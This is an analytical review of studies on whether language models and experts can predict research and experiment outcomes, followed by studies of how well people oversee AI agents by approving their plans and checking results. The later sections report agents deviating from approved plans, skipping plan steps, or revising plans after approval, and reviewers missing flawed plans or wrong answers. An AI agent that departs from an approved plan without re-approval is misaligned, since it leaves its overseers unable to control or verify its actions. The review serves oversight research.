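Wen and colleagues also combined the answers of the best expert on each topic, and they treat the resulting score of 60% as a ceiling on human performance. But they chose those experts by their scores on the same 45 pairs used to calculate the 60%. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would score about 69% on average, so the 60% is no evidence that even the best experts could predict the results.

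### What 45 pairs can show

Both scores are imprecise because they come from so few pairs. The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the system. The experts may have had a slight ability to predict these results, and the system may have had none.

The system and the experts judged the same pairs, so the fairest test uses only the pairs on which they disagreed. The system got seven more pairs right than the experts did. If it was right on eight pairs that the experts got wrong, and wrong on only one that they got right, that lead would be statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the counts were nine and two, it wouldn't be (p = 0.07). If the two sets of answers were unrelated, the counts would have been about 15 and eight, and a lead of seven could easily be luck.

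The scoring rule favoured the experts, though. Language models often pick whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues gave the model each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted its answer as right only if it picked the better idea both times. Under this rule, random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first idea would score zero. The experts answered each pair once, so guessing would have given them 50%.

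Under this rule, GPT-4.1's score of 52% is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, although Wen and colleagues describe models without fine-tuning as no better than random. Someone who used GPT-4.1's answer whenever it was consistent and tossed a coin otherwise would be right between 52% and 76% of the time, depending on how often the model gave inconsistent answers.

The system's 77% on the full test is much more reliable, since chance would typically move it by only about a point. The experts never took the full test, and their 45 pairs were harder than average for the system. People might have scored higher on the other pairs.

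To check whether their system relied on superficial clues, Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features that might distinguish the ideas the system preferred, such as being more complicated or more specialised, and kept 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% of the others. It seems to have relied on such features somewhat, but it couldn't have reached 68.5% by using them alone. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas barely affected its accuracy.

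A bigger problem is that the descriptions came from finished papers. Someone who knows which part of a method worked will probably describe that part in more detail, even without mentioning results. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished projects from the Stanford execution study, pairing each new idea with an existing method. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), with a 95% range of 47% to 78%. This is encouraging, but 33 pairs are too few to rule out guessing, and these descriptions also came from papers written after the experiments.

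### A small model trained on past results

Fine-tuning improved GPT-4.1's forecasts, and it can also improve those of a much smaller model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, and tested it on 869 pairs. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 77.1%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%. They used the same rule about swapping the order, so guessing would score about 25%.

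Mule and colleagues kept the test ideas out of the training data, but they took both sets of ideas from the same leaderboards and years. The small model could therefore learn what kind of method tends to do well on a particular benchmark and apply that to other methods on the same benchmark. That skill is less useful for judging a proposal to do something new.

A second test suggests that much of the small model's advantage came from this kind of familiarity. The small model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0% on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, and from papers published in 2024 or later. These pairs were also harder because they included near-ties, whereas the main test used only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

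The small model learned something general enough to apply to a test set supplied by Wen and colleagues, where it scored 63.4%. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers, scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare these results with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored without fine-tuning. Both versions were still well behind the best system, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which scored 77%.

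In both studies, the version that did best on the main test picks a winner without giving reasons. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning lowered its accuracy to 48%. One version of the small model gives coherent reasons, which a person can examine, and was still right on 71% of the pairs in its main test. The version that scored 67.5% on the other test set also gives reasons, but they often became superficial during training. For example, it would choose an idea for being "more recent" when neither description had a date.

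### Predicting how much a change will help

Someone choosing between experiments needs to know how much each is likely to help, as well as which is better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to estimate that amount as a number. They used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The tasks included identifying dog breeds from photographs and predicting taxi fares. For each task, they started with a solution that would have placed near the middle of the rankings.

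Three language models proposed changes to these solutions and carried them out, with each run limited to 15 minutes. Removing failures left 269 ideas. The five forecasters saw the current code and its score, the proposed change, and the new lines of code, then predicted the new score. Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation for that task so they could combine results across tasks.

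| Model | R² | Right direction | Slope of predicted against actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

An R² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, far above the 0.1 for NIH's funded grants. By the selection-gain formula, choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 rates highest would give about 70% of the gain from choosing with perfect foresight.

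But the ideas varied more than real proposals do, because Bansal and colleagues told the models to write half of them to look sensible but make the score worse. This is the opposite of range restriction, and it makes forecasters seem more accurate. If the predictions for ideas meant to help were only half as spread out as those for the full set, the correlation would fall from 0.7 to about 0.44, and R² to about 0.19.

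Predicting whether an idea would improve the score was also easier than it sounds. About 43% of the ideas did, so always predicting no improvement would be right about 57% of the time. Knowing which model proposed an idea could help more. When Bansal and colleagues asked for improvements, 88% of Fable 5.1's ideas worked, compared with 52% of Kimi K3's. Someone who knew only that Fable 5.1 was trying to improve the score could predict success every time and be right for 88% of its ideas without reading them.

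Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2. This finding is a misleading guide to reading a forecast, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would underestimate the largest changes, which are partly due to things nobody could have known beforehand. With an R² of 0.49, such a forecaster's predicted changes would have a slope of 0.49 against the actual changes. Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61.

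Someone using a forecast knows the prediction but not the result, so they need the slope of actual results on predictions, which is R² divided by the slope in the table. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.80, so when it predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. The other models' figures are between 0.6 and 0.7, so all five models' predictions were too large on average.

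The models' forecasts were only slightly worse when they saw only the idea and the current solution, without the new code. R² fell for the three strongest models, mostly by less than the margin of error, and hardly changed for the other two. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. It was also the only model whose total gain from the idea alone to the full set of information was clearly larger than the noise.

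This makes sense because the ideas were precise. One was to change a single setting from 0.3 to 0.03, which different people would do in much the same way. In a separate test, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each carried out the same 66 ideas and got nearly the same result for 58 of them. A proposal for a five-year research project leaves much more for the people carrying it out to decide.

Even so, some precise ideas had surprising results. GPT-6 Astra proposed that change of setting to make the score on the dog-breed task worse, and Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by one standard deviation. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 on a task about identifying toxic comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust it on a new problem. Each experiment also ran only once, so some of the errors may be random variation that no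 forecaster could have predicted.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

Unlike Bansal and colleagues' study, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) included human forecasters. It contains 405 questions about natural science experiments from papers published after March 2025. Specialists described each experiment's set-up and what the researchers measured, then asked what happened. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, 32% asked for a written answer, and 28% asked for a number, which had to fall within a range the specialists considered close enough.

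The 15 models were right on 14% to 26% of the questions, and the human experts on about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would score 10% to 13%. The experts worked in the subfields they were asked about, and three-quarters had doctorates. Even so, they were right on only 9% of the chemistry questions, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics.

Models and experts differed much more in how well their own ratings indicated which answers were likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues asked each forecaster to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict the outcome without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on those they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Their stated confidence in their answers was similarly uninformative about their accuracy.

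Sehwag and colleagues call this good calibration by the experts. A rating from 1 to 5 isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated in the usual sense, but it did separate good predictions from bad ones. Even if an expert is usually wrong, ratings that show which predictions are likely to be right are useful to anyone deciding whether to run an experiment.

Models also did better on the questions that experts rated as predictable, even though the models couldn't identify those questions themselves. So a person could judge whether an outcome is predictable before asking a model to predict it. Some of the difference in accuracy may be due to question format, since models did best on multiple-choice questions and experts may have rated those as more predictable too.

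However, few questions were predictable. Experts averaged only 20% overall, so they could have given the top rating to at most about a fifth of the questions.

The strongest models tested on SciPredict, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are older than the ones Bansal and colleagues used. Models that did better on a general test of difficult questions tended to do better on SciPredict (r = 0.46), so newer ones would probably score higher. It is harder to say whether they would also be better at identifying which of their predictions are likely to be wrong.

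### Experiments on people

Forecasters do much better on some experiments in the social sciences. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and other people to forecast the effects of 15 ways of motivating workers, including different rates of pay. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and better than 96% of the individual forecasts. This fits the evidence on grant review that averaging more opinions helps.

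Citations, academic rank and field didn't predict who would forecast well. Experts made smaller errors than non-experts but were no better at ranking the treatments. A funder that needs only a ranking might therefore get one from non-experts for much less than professors would cost.

Language models now match experts on some of these tasks. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. They asked GPT-4 to answer as various kinds of Americans would, with and without the message or other treatment being tested, and used the difference between the simulated answers as its forecast of the treatment's effect.

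Across 469 effects, GPT-4's forecasts were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of this work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's forecasts and the actual effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy didn't come only from published results in that data. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, but still similar to that of experts' pooled forecasts.

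The economist Steve Bickley reports in an article on the study that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The overestimate wouldn't matter to a researcher choosing the best of ten messages, but it would matter to a health department deciding whether a single message is worth paying for. Bickley also reports that the average of human and model forecasts was more accurate than either alone, which suggests that people and models make somewhat different mistakes.

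Two other studies had similar results. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues) compared forecasts by GPT-4 and 119 experts for a large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the average of the experts. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a fairly small model on data from 210 past experiments. The model's predictions for new studies matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than before the training, and 13% better than those of GPT-4o, a larger model.

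Models seem to predict results less accurately outside surveys. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, found that a model predicted the results of 276 economics experiments in real-world settings with 78% accuracy, but did poorly on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Many of the 276 experiments came from well-known papers, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

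### Why the results differ

BrainBench tests neuroscience knowledge by asking forecasters to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. Models were right 81.4% of the time and neuroscientists 63.4%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. The task is much easier than it sounds, since even a small fine-tuned model can do it more than 80% of the time, as Wen and colleagues point out. A model may notice that the altered results don't fit the rest of the abstract, a clue that a proposal doesn't contain.

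The scores also need different baselines.

| Test | What forecasters predicted | Score without any foresight | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Better of two AI ideas | 25% for models, 50% for people | 64.4% | 48.9% |
| Mule and colleagues | Better of two AI ideas | 25% | 77.1% trained, 61.1% GPT-5 | No comparison |
| Bansal and colleagues | Whether a change improves a score | 57% | 69% to 82% | No comparison |
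| Sehwag and colleagues | Result of a natural-science experiment | 10% to 13% | 14% to 26% | About 20% |
| BrainBench | Which abstract is real | 50% | 81.4% | 63.4% |

Choosing between two options is easier than producing an answer. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions, nearly every model did worse on the same experiments. A model that scores 20% on SciPredict could therefore be better at forecasting than it looks when compared with one that scores 77% when choosing between two options.

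Newer models are probably better forecasters, but tests on different tasks can't show by how much. In the clearest comparison, from Wen and colleagues' study, training on past pairs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 25 points but the older GPT-3.5's by only nine. GPT-3.5's knowledge ended in 2021, so it may have lacked the background to understand recent ideas.

Whether extra background improves a model's forecasts depends on what it covers and who wrote it. Summaries of whole related papers raised GPT-4.1's score on a sample of 600 pairs from 42% to 53%, while abstracts alone lowered it to 39%. On SciPredict, background written by specialists raised the models' accuracy by about three points, but background the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. Padding a proposal with text from a language model could similarly make the project's outcome harder to predict.

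The social science forecasts may be so accurate because the results of those experiments depend little on anything outside the text. A survey experiment often shows people a message and asks them questions, and GPT-4 could read both. Averaging many participants' answers also removes most of the random variation. But a description of a chemistry experiment may leave out an impurity or a temperature change that decides the result.

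For AI research ideas, the accuracy of predictions seems to be limited at least partly by the reviewers. The fine-tuned model's 77% accuracy shows that the descriptions and earlier papers contained useful information, and the experts used little or none of it on the pairs they judged. But the model learned from 6,000 examples with answers, and researchers, like judges of startups, seldom get such clear feedback. The experts might have done better with similar practice.

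In the natural sciences, the document more often seems to lack the information needed to predict the result. Models and experts were about equally accurate overall despite knowing different things, and the models did worst on the questions that experts thought nobody could answer without running the experiment.

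## What people notice when they approve an AI agent's action plan

Like a grant reviewer, someone approving an AI agent's plan has to predict an outcome from a document, but the conditions are very different. Some agents let the user step in again after approving the plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent can browse the web and run code. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser at any point, and they must approve actions that can't be undone.

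An agent's user typically decides alone, often in seconds, and may make many decisions in a day. The user also has to think more about harm than a grant panel does, since an agent may pay the wrong bill or delete the wrong file. But the user often sees the result within minutes, so a regular user could get the quick feedback that judges of startups lack.

Users can also reduce how much they have to predict by giving agents smaller tasks. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, developers working on a company's production software usually gave agents only small, well-defined tasks. One participant described tasks that take an agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute.

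### Six everyday tasks

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, ran the most direct test of whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. Their analysis covers 248 people recruited online who worked on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an agent running GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The agent's plans were correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

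He and colleagues randomly varied whether people could edit the plan, and whether the agent executed it by itself or people could approve, correct or replace each action. Everyone answered a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome.

The table covers the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene, so the agent used the plan they judged.

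| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Both transactions in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Unnecessary last step | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | None | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

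Another 64 people also couldn't edit the plans but could intervene later. Across both groups, about 87% of answers expressed trust in the plan, whether it was flawed or correct, so the answers distinguished flawed plans from correct ones no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5). The two groups gave about 380 answers on each kind of plan, so for these six plans the true difference in trust is probably no more than about five percentage points. The flawed plans were also for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should have made users more suspicious.

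But an ordinary reader would have struggled to see these flaws. The currency plan had a main step called "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", with buying euros and selling dollars listed underneath. This agent turned each main step into one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan still listed everything the user had asked for. Missing the problem shows that people didn't know the system well, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would notice a plan to buy the wrong currency.

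The last step of the repair plan was to send the reservation number to the user. The agent had no action for sending a message, and in the example run that He and colleagues print, it submitted the repair request a second time. To see the risk in this harmless-sounding step, a reader would have had to know which actions the agent could take, as well as what the plan said.

He and colleagues also judged people's trust by the quality of the plan rather than its outcome. They write in their appendix that the missing step in the credit card plan prevents the agent from completing the task, but the agent succeeded in 78% of automatic runs. The 79% of people who trusted that plan were mostly right about the outcome, although He and colleagues count them as wrong.

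Comparing trust with outcomes is more useful for plan approval, and people still did badly by that measure. Among the 63 people in the table, trust averaged 87% and success 54%. Across the six tasks, trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while success ranged from 0% to 98%. Six tasks are too few to estimate how well people predict outcomes in general, but these users were clearly overconfident about several of them.

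### When people edited the plans

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On He and colleagues' five-point scale, average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7.

Editing helped with the currency task. No run completed both transactions without it, but 10% to 13% did when people could split the faulty step in two. Editing made the correct plans worse, lowering their average scores from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. When the agent ran by itself, its success rate on the alarm task fell from 95% with the original plan to 75% with edited ones.

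Editing can't improve a plan that already has the top score, so the overall fall in scores depends partly on the researchers' choice to make half the plans correct. Editing would look better if most plans were bad. People deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added or split them, and some complained that the plans had too much detail. They may have removed details that looked unnecessary but that the agent needed.

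Editing also made the work more demanding and left people less confident in the plans. One participant found planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Three of the default plans had flaws, but leaving them unchanged is a reasonable response to a long list of steps.

### A perfect plan that usually failed

The trip to Japan shows the difference between the quality of a plan and the quality of its execution. The user wanted to visit a list of sights, including a deer park on a particular day, and to stay in hotels costing at most 10,000 yen a night. Under the plan, the agent would draw up itineraries, ask the user to choose one, and book hotels within the budget. He et al. gave this plan full marks.

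When the agent ran by itself, it chose an itinerary without asking, and usually picked one that didn't match the request. Only 6% of these runs succeeded, compared with 23% when people could correct each action. Most people who trusted the plan had judged its text correctly but still mispredicted the outcome. Reading the plan more carefully wouldn't have helped, because they needed to know how this agent would handle the choice of itinerary, or to catch the mistake when it happened.

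Letting people intervene while the agent carried out the plan did not consistently help. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, average success was 54% when the agent ran by itself and 53% when they could intervene. Even on the trip to Japan, more than three-quarters of the runs with a person involved still failed.

Across all groups, 235 of the 717 runs that started from a perfect plan gave a wrong result. In nearly all of these failures, the agent either got a detail of an action wrong or failed to produce a valid action. The success rate was 67% with perfect plans, 59% with plans rated 3 or 4, and 2% with plans rated 1 or 2. This resembles the view that reviewers can reject weak proposals but can't rank good ones. However, the low-rated plans came largely from the currency task, so the pattern may reflect that task more than plans in general.

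GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer agents make fewer mistakes of this kind, but *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) found a similar gap with more recent models. The researchers tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. To separate planning from execution, they gave the agents plans based on experts' notes about the essential steps. With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%.

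The failures were mostly mundane. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its attempts to open a link directly led to pages that didn't exist. A reader couldn't foresee either problem from a plan step like "go to the gift card page".

These are small, cheap models, so their success rates are a poor guide to what the best current agents can do. The researchers used GPT-5 nano to judge whether each task had succeeded, including tasks it had carried out itself, although they checked a sample by hand. The gap between planning and execution is probably smaller for stronger models, but the study doesn't show by how much.

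Aghzal and colleagues also let the agents revise their own plans after exploring the website. The new plans looked less like the experts' plans but worked substantially better. This is a problem for approval in advance, because an agent may be able to write its most useful plan only after it has started. Unless it asks for approval again, it would then be following a plan the user never approved.

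### Whether agents do what the plan says

Approving a plan is pointless if the agent ignores it. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) tested whether agents follow their plans, using pairs of plans that differed in which piece of information the agent should look up first. For example, one plan might tell a shop's customer-service agent to look up order A first, while the other might tell it to start with order B.

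The plans strongly affected what the agent looked up first. On the shop tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 91% of runs when the plan favoured A, but in 0.3% when the plan favoured B. With no plan, it looked up A first in 85% of runs. Someone who compared only the plan favouring A with no plan would see a six-point difference and might wrongly conclude that the agent barely used its plan. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap.

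Without a plan, an agent's choices can also be fairly arbitrary. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of a customer's records, the share of runs in which the agent chose A first fell by 63 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model and type of task. Agents with a plan almost always followed it, whatever the order. So a user who approves a plan that states a priority is settling a choice that might otherwise have depended on the order of a list.

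Following the plan did little to improve success, though. Li and colleagues ran 40 tasks to completion with three models, in 1,080 runs. Compared with having no plan, having one changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points. On the shop and airline tasks, the changes ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 points, and chance could explain all of them. The largest fall was on 12 tasks involving things like email, travel and banking, where Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate fell from 100% to 81%. The plan had a fairly weak effect on what the model looked up first in those tasks, so it's hard to attribute the fall to the agent following a bad priority.

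The result from Li and colleagues is weak evidence that plans are useless, because they deliberately chose tasks where the agent could look up the information in either order. A plan to refund the wrong customer would matter much more than the order of lookups. But an agent can follow an approved priority closely and still fail, so a user learns little about whether the job will succeed by watching the agent carry out the first step as agreed.

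Agents may also drift from their plans during longer jobs. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent using four different models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. On a harder set of problems, compliance with the plan fell by an average of 13% across the models.

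Agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without one, and reminding them of it every five steps helped further. They did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. That is a good reason to let users reject plans, but it also means users can do harm by editing them. Some sensible-sounding additions, such as running the existing tests before starting, lowered success when they didn't fit the model's usual way of working.

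The agents received this plan as a general instruction, so the results may not apply to a plan that an agent writes for one task and a user approves. An agent might follow its own plan more closely, since that plan would suit how the model already works.

### Finding mistakes in the agent's work

Users could learn which plans to trust by seeing how earlier ones turned out, but only if they can recognise a bad result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this in three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

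In the first study, people used Magentic-UI for several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

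The aquarium also charged different prices on different days and offered a discount to Washington residents. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere. A plan written before the agent opened the website could hardly have mentioned these choices. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise argue that agents make many assumptions at moments nobody can predict when the plan is written.

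In the second experiment, people judged the agent's finished answers using different summaries of its work. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which could explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. Plan approval may be prone to the same mistake, because a plan shows the user little except the process.

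The researchers then built a new interface around the checklist and compared it with a version of the original. Twelve new people judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgments) to 77% (37 of 48). The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

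The new interface made people more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 with the original interface. These numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Participants missed nearly half of the errors even though they had the agent's full record, a web browser and about five minutes per task. Someone reading a plan has much less information. A user who overlooks a bad result also loses the chance to learn from it.

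### How often people say yes

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people using its coding agent on their own projects approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of plans.

Anthropic uses the 97% figure to argue for replacing most of these requests with automatic checks, and suggests that many users approve by reflex. The company has a product to promote, and the figure doesn't prove that users approve by reflex. Most commands are safe, so a user who read every one carefully would also approve nearly all of them.

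The 39% figure shows that many users don't approve every plan automatically. They were much more critical than the people in He and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because they knew what they wanted and would be affected by the result. Asking for another version is also easy, and some users may choose to see a plan because they expect to change it. But Anthropic doesn't report how the rejected plans would have turned out, so the figure doesn't show whether users identified bad plans any better than they would have by chance.

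Software companies can check whether approved plans lead to code that people use. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024) reports a trial at Atlassian, where an agent wrote a plan for a task, waited for an engineer's approval, and then wrote the code. Engineers could open a pull request, which asks colleagues to add the change to the shared code.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Agent produced a plan | 527 |
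| Engineer approved the plan | 433 |
| Agent produced code | 376 |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 |
| Colleagues merged the code | 56 |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but only about 13% of the approved plans ended in merged code. The biggest drop-off came after the agent had written the code, when engineers opened a pull request for only a quarter of the tasks. They evidently found problems in the code that they hadn't seen in the plan, or decided it would be quicker to finish the job themselves.

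The engineers may still have judged the plans well, because an agent can write bad code from a good plan, and this one used models from 2024 or earlier. As in the grant studies, we also don't know how the rejected proposals would have turned out, because the agent didn't carry them out. If none of them would have led to usable code, then 13% could reflect good judgment. The system did produce useful work. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports about 900 merged pull requests.

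Merging is also an imperfect measure of success, because it is another human approval. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests written by agents and found no sign in 79% of them that a reviewer had asked for changes or edited the code. People had visibly intervened in 29 of 49 requests from GitHub's Copilot, but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. For requests with no visible intervention, the public record doesn't show whether reviewers read the code carefully and found nothing to change or barely looked at it.

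### What approval can still catch

Most of these results concern technical flaws and mistakes during execution, which are hard to see in a plan. Plan approval should work better when the agent has misunderstood what the user wants. The user then only has to compare the plan with their own intentions, which they know better than any expert does, and doesn't have to forecast anything.

He and colleagues couldn't properly test whether reading a plan helps people notice mistakes in their own requests, because their participants were working from someone else's instructions. In the flight task, the user mentions a meeting next Wednesday but asks for flights tomorrow. The agent's plan was correct because it followed the request. Unless tomorrow was Wednesday, a real traveller who saw "tomorrow" in the plan might have realised that they had given the wrong date. The participants had no reason to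 object because they weren't going to the meeting themselves.

Many people using Magentic-UI added their own preferences at the planning stage, and several wanted the agent to ask more questions before it started, such as what their restaurant budget was or whether they were vegan. A plan lets people mention such things before the agent spends time on the wrong job.

Catching a misunderstanding early also takes little time. Suppose reading a plan takes one minute and a run in the wrong direction wastes 30 minutes. Reading is worthwhile if it prevents at least one such run in every 30 plans, ignoring the time lost by sending back good plans by mistake. A user could meet that standard while missing most technical flaws.

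People don't always know what they want when they approve a plan, so their approval can't cover preferences they form later. Several Magentic-UI users changed their goals after seeing part of the result, for example by adding dishes to an order once they had seen the menu.

Even then, a plan can show where the agent will make a choice. The flight plan included the step "Select a suitable outbound flight" but set no limit on the price. The user can notice this and add a limit before the agent books anything, without having to predict which flight it will pick.

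## When approval is enough and when a trial is needed

A user can catch flaws that are hard to see in a plan by having the agent try the plan on a small scale first, for example on a copy of the data, or by letting the agent finish and then checking the result. The best choice depends on how well the user judges plans, how many plans are bad, how much time and money a trial takes, and whether the user can undo any harm from a bad plan.

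### What each kind of check is worth

Suppose an agent writes 100 plans and 20 of them are bad. In the experiment with six everyday tasks, people trusted about 87% of plans, whether or not the plans were flawed. A reviewer like that would approve about 70 good plans and 17 bad ones, so 20% of the approved plans would be bad, the same share as before review. A better reviewer might approve 90% of the good plans and 40% of the bad ones. That makes 72 good plans and 8 bad ones, so the bad share falls to 10%.

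The better reviewer also rejected 8 good plans, which loses the time those plans would have saved. Suppose a good plan saves the user 30 minutes and a bad one takes 60 minutes to fix. Reading a plan takes one minute. A trial takes three minutes, exposes 80% of bad plans and never rejects a good one. Checking the result afterwards also takes three minutes. It catches half of the bad results, about the share that Magentic-UI's users caught, and cuts the repair time for those from 60 minutes to 15.

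The table shows the total time saved over 100 plans when the better reviewer reads them. In the last column, one bad plan in 20 also permanently destroys 100 hours of work.

| Approach | Minutes saved, all harm repairable | Minutes saved, some harm permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Run every plan unread | 1,200 | −4,800 |
| Run every plan, check results afterwards | 1,350 | −4,650 |
| Read every plan, run the approved ones | 1,580 | −820 |
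| Try every plan first, without reading | 1,860 | 660 |
| Read every plan, then try the approved ones | 1,724 | 1,244 |

If the user can repair all the harm a plan might do, a trial that takes little time or money is better than reading the plan. Doing both is slightly worse than the trial alone, because the reader rejects good plans that would have passed the trial. If some harm is permanent, it's worth losing a few good plans to stop more of the bad ones. Checking afterwards hardly helps in that case, because the work is already lost.

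Once a reviewer has approved a plan, a trial is worth running if

share of approved plans that are bad × share of those the trial exposes × cost of a bad plan > cost of the trial

If the harm is repairable, the left side is 0.10 × 0.8 × 60, or 4.8 minutes, for the better reviewer and 9.6 minutes for the reviewer who approves 87% of plans. If permanent losses are included, the average loss from a bad plan is 360 minutes, so even the better reviewer should be willing to spend nearly half an hour on a trial.

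The share of plans that are bad matters just as much. If only 5% were bad, the better reviewer would stop three bad plans and nine or ten good ones, and the user would save more time by not reading the plans. With these numbers, and if any harm can be repaired, reading saves time only when more than about 10% of plans are bad. So as agents improve, routine approval could become a waste of time for anyone whose judgment stays the same, except where a mistake would be very harmful.

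The example assumes that a trial exposes 80% of the bad plans the reader missed, which favors trials. A trial adds less if it tends to miss the same flaws as the reader. The example also understates the value of reading, because a user can send a good plan back with a comment and lose only a few minutes.

### How often an agent should ask

A user can also stop the agent partway through the real job and check the work so far. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when to pause. They first watched eight people use three existing agents, and seven of them disliked seeing the work only at the end. When a result was wrong, people usually checked the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, explained how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there.

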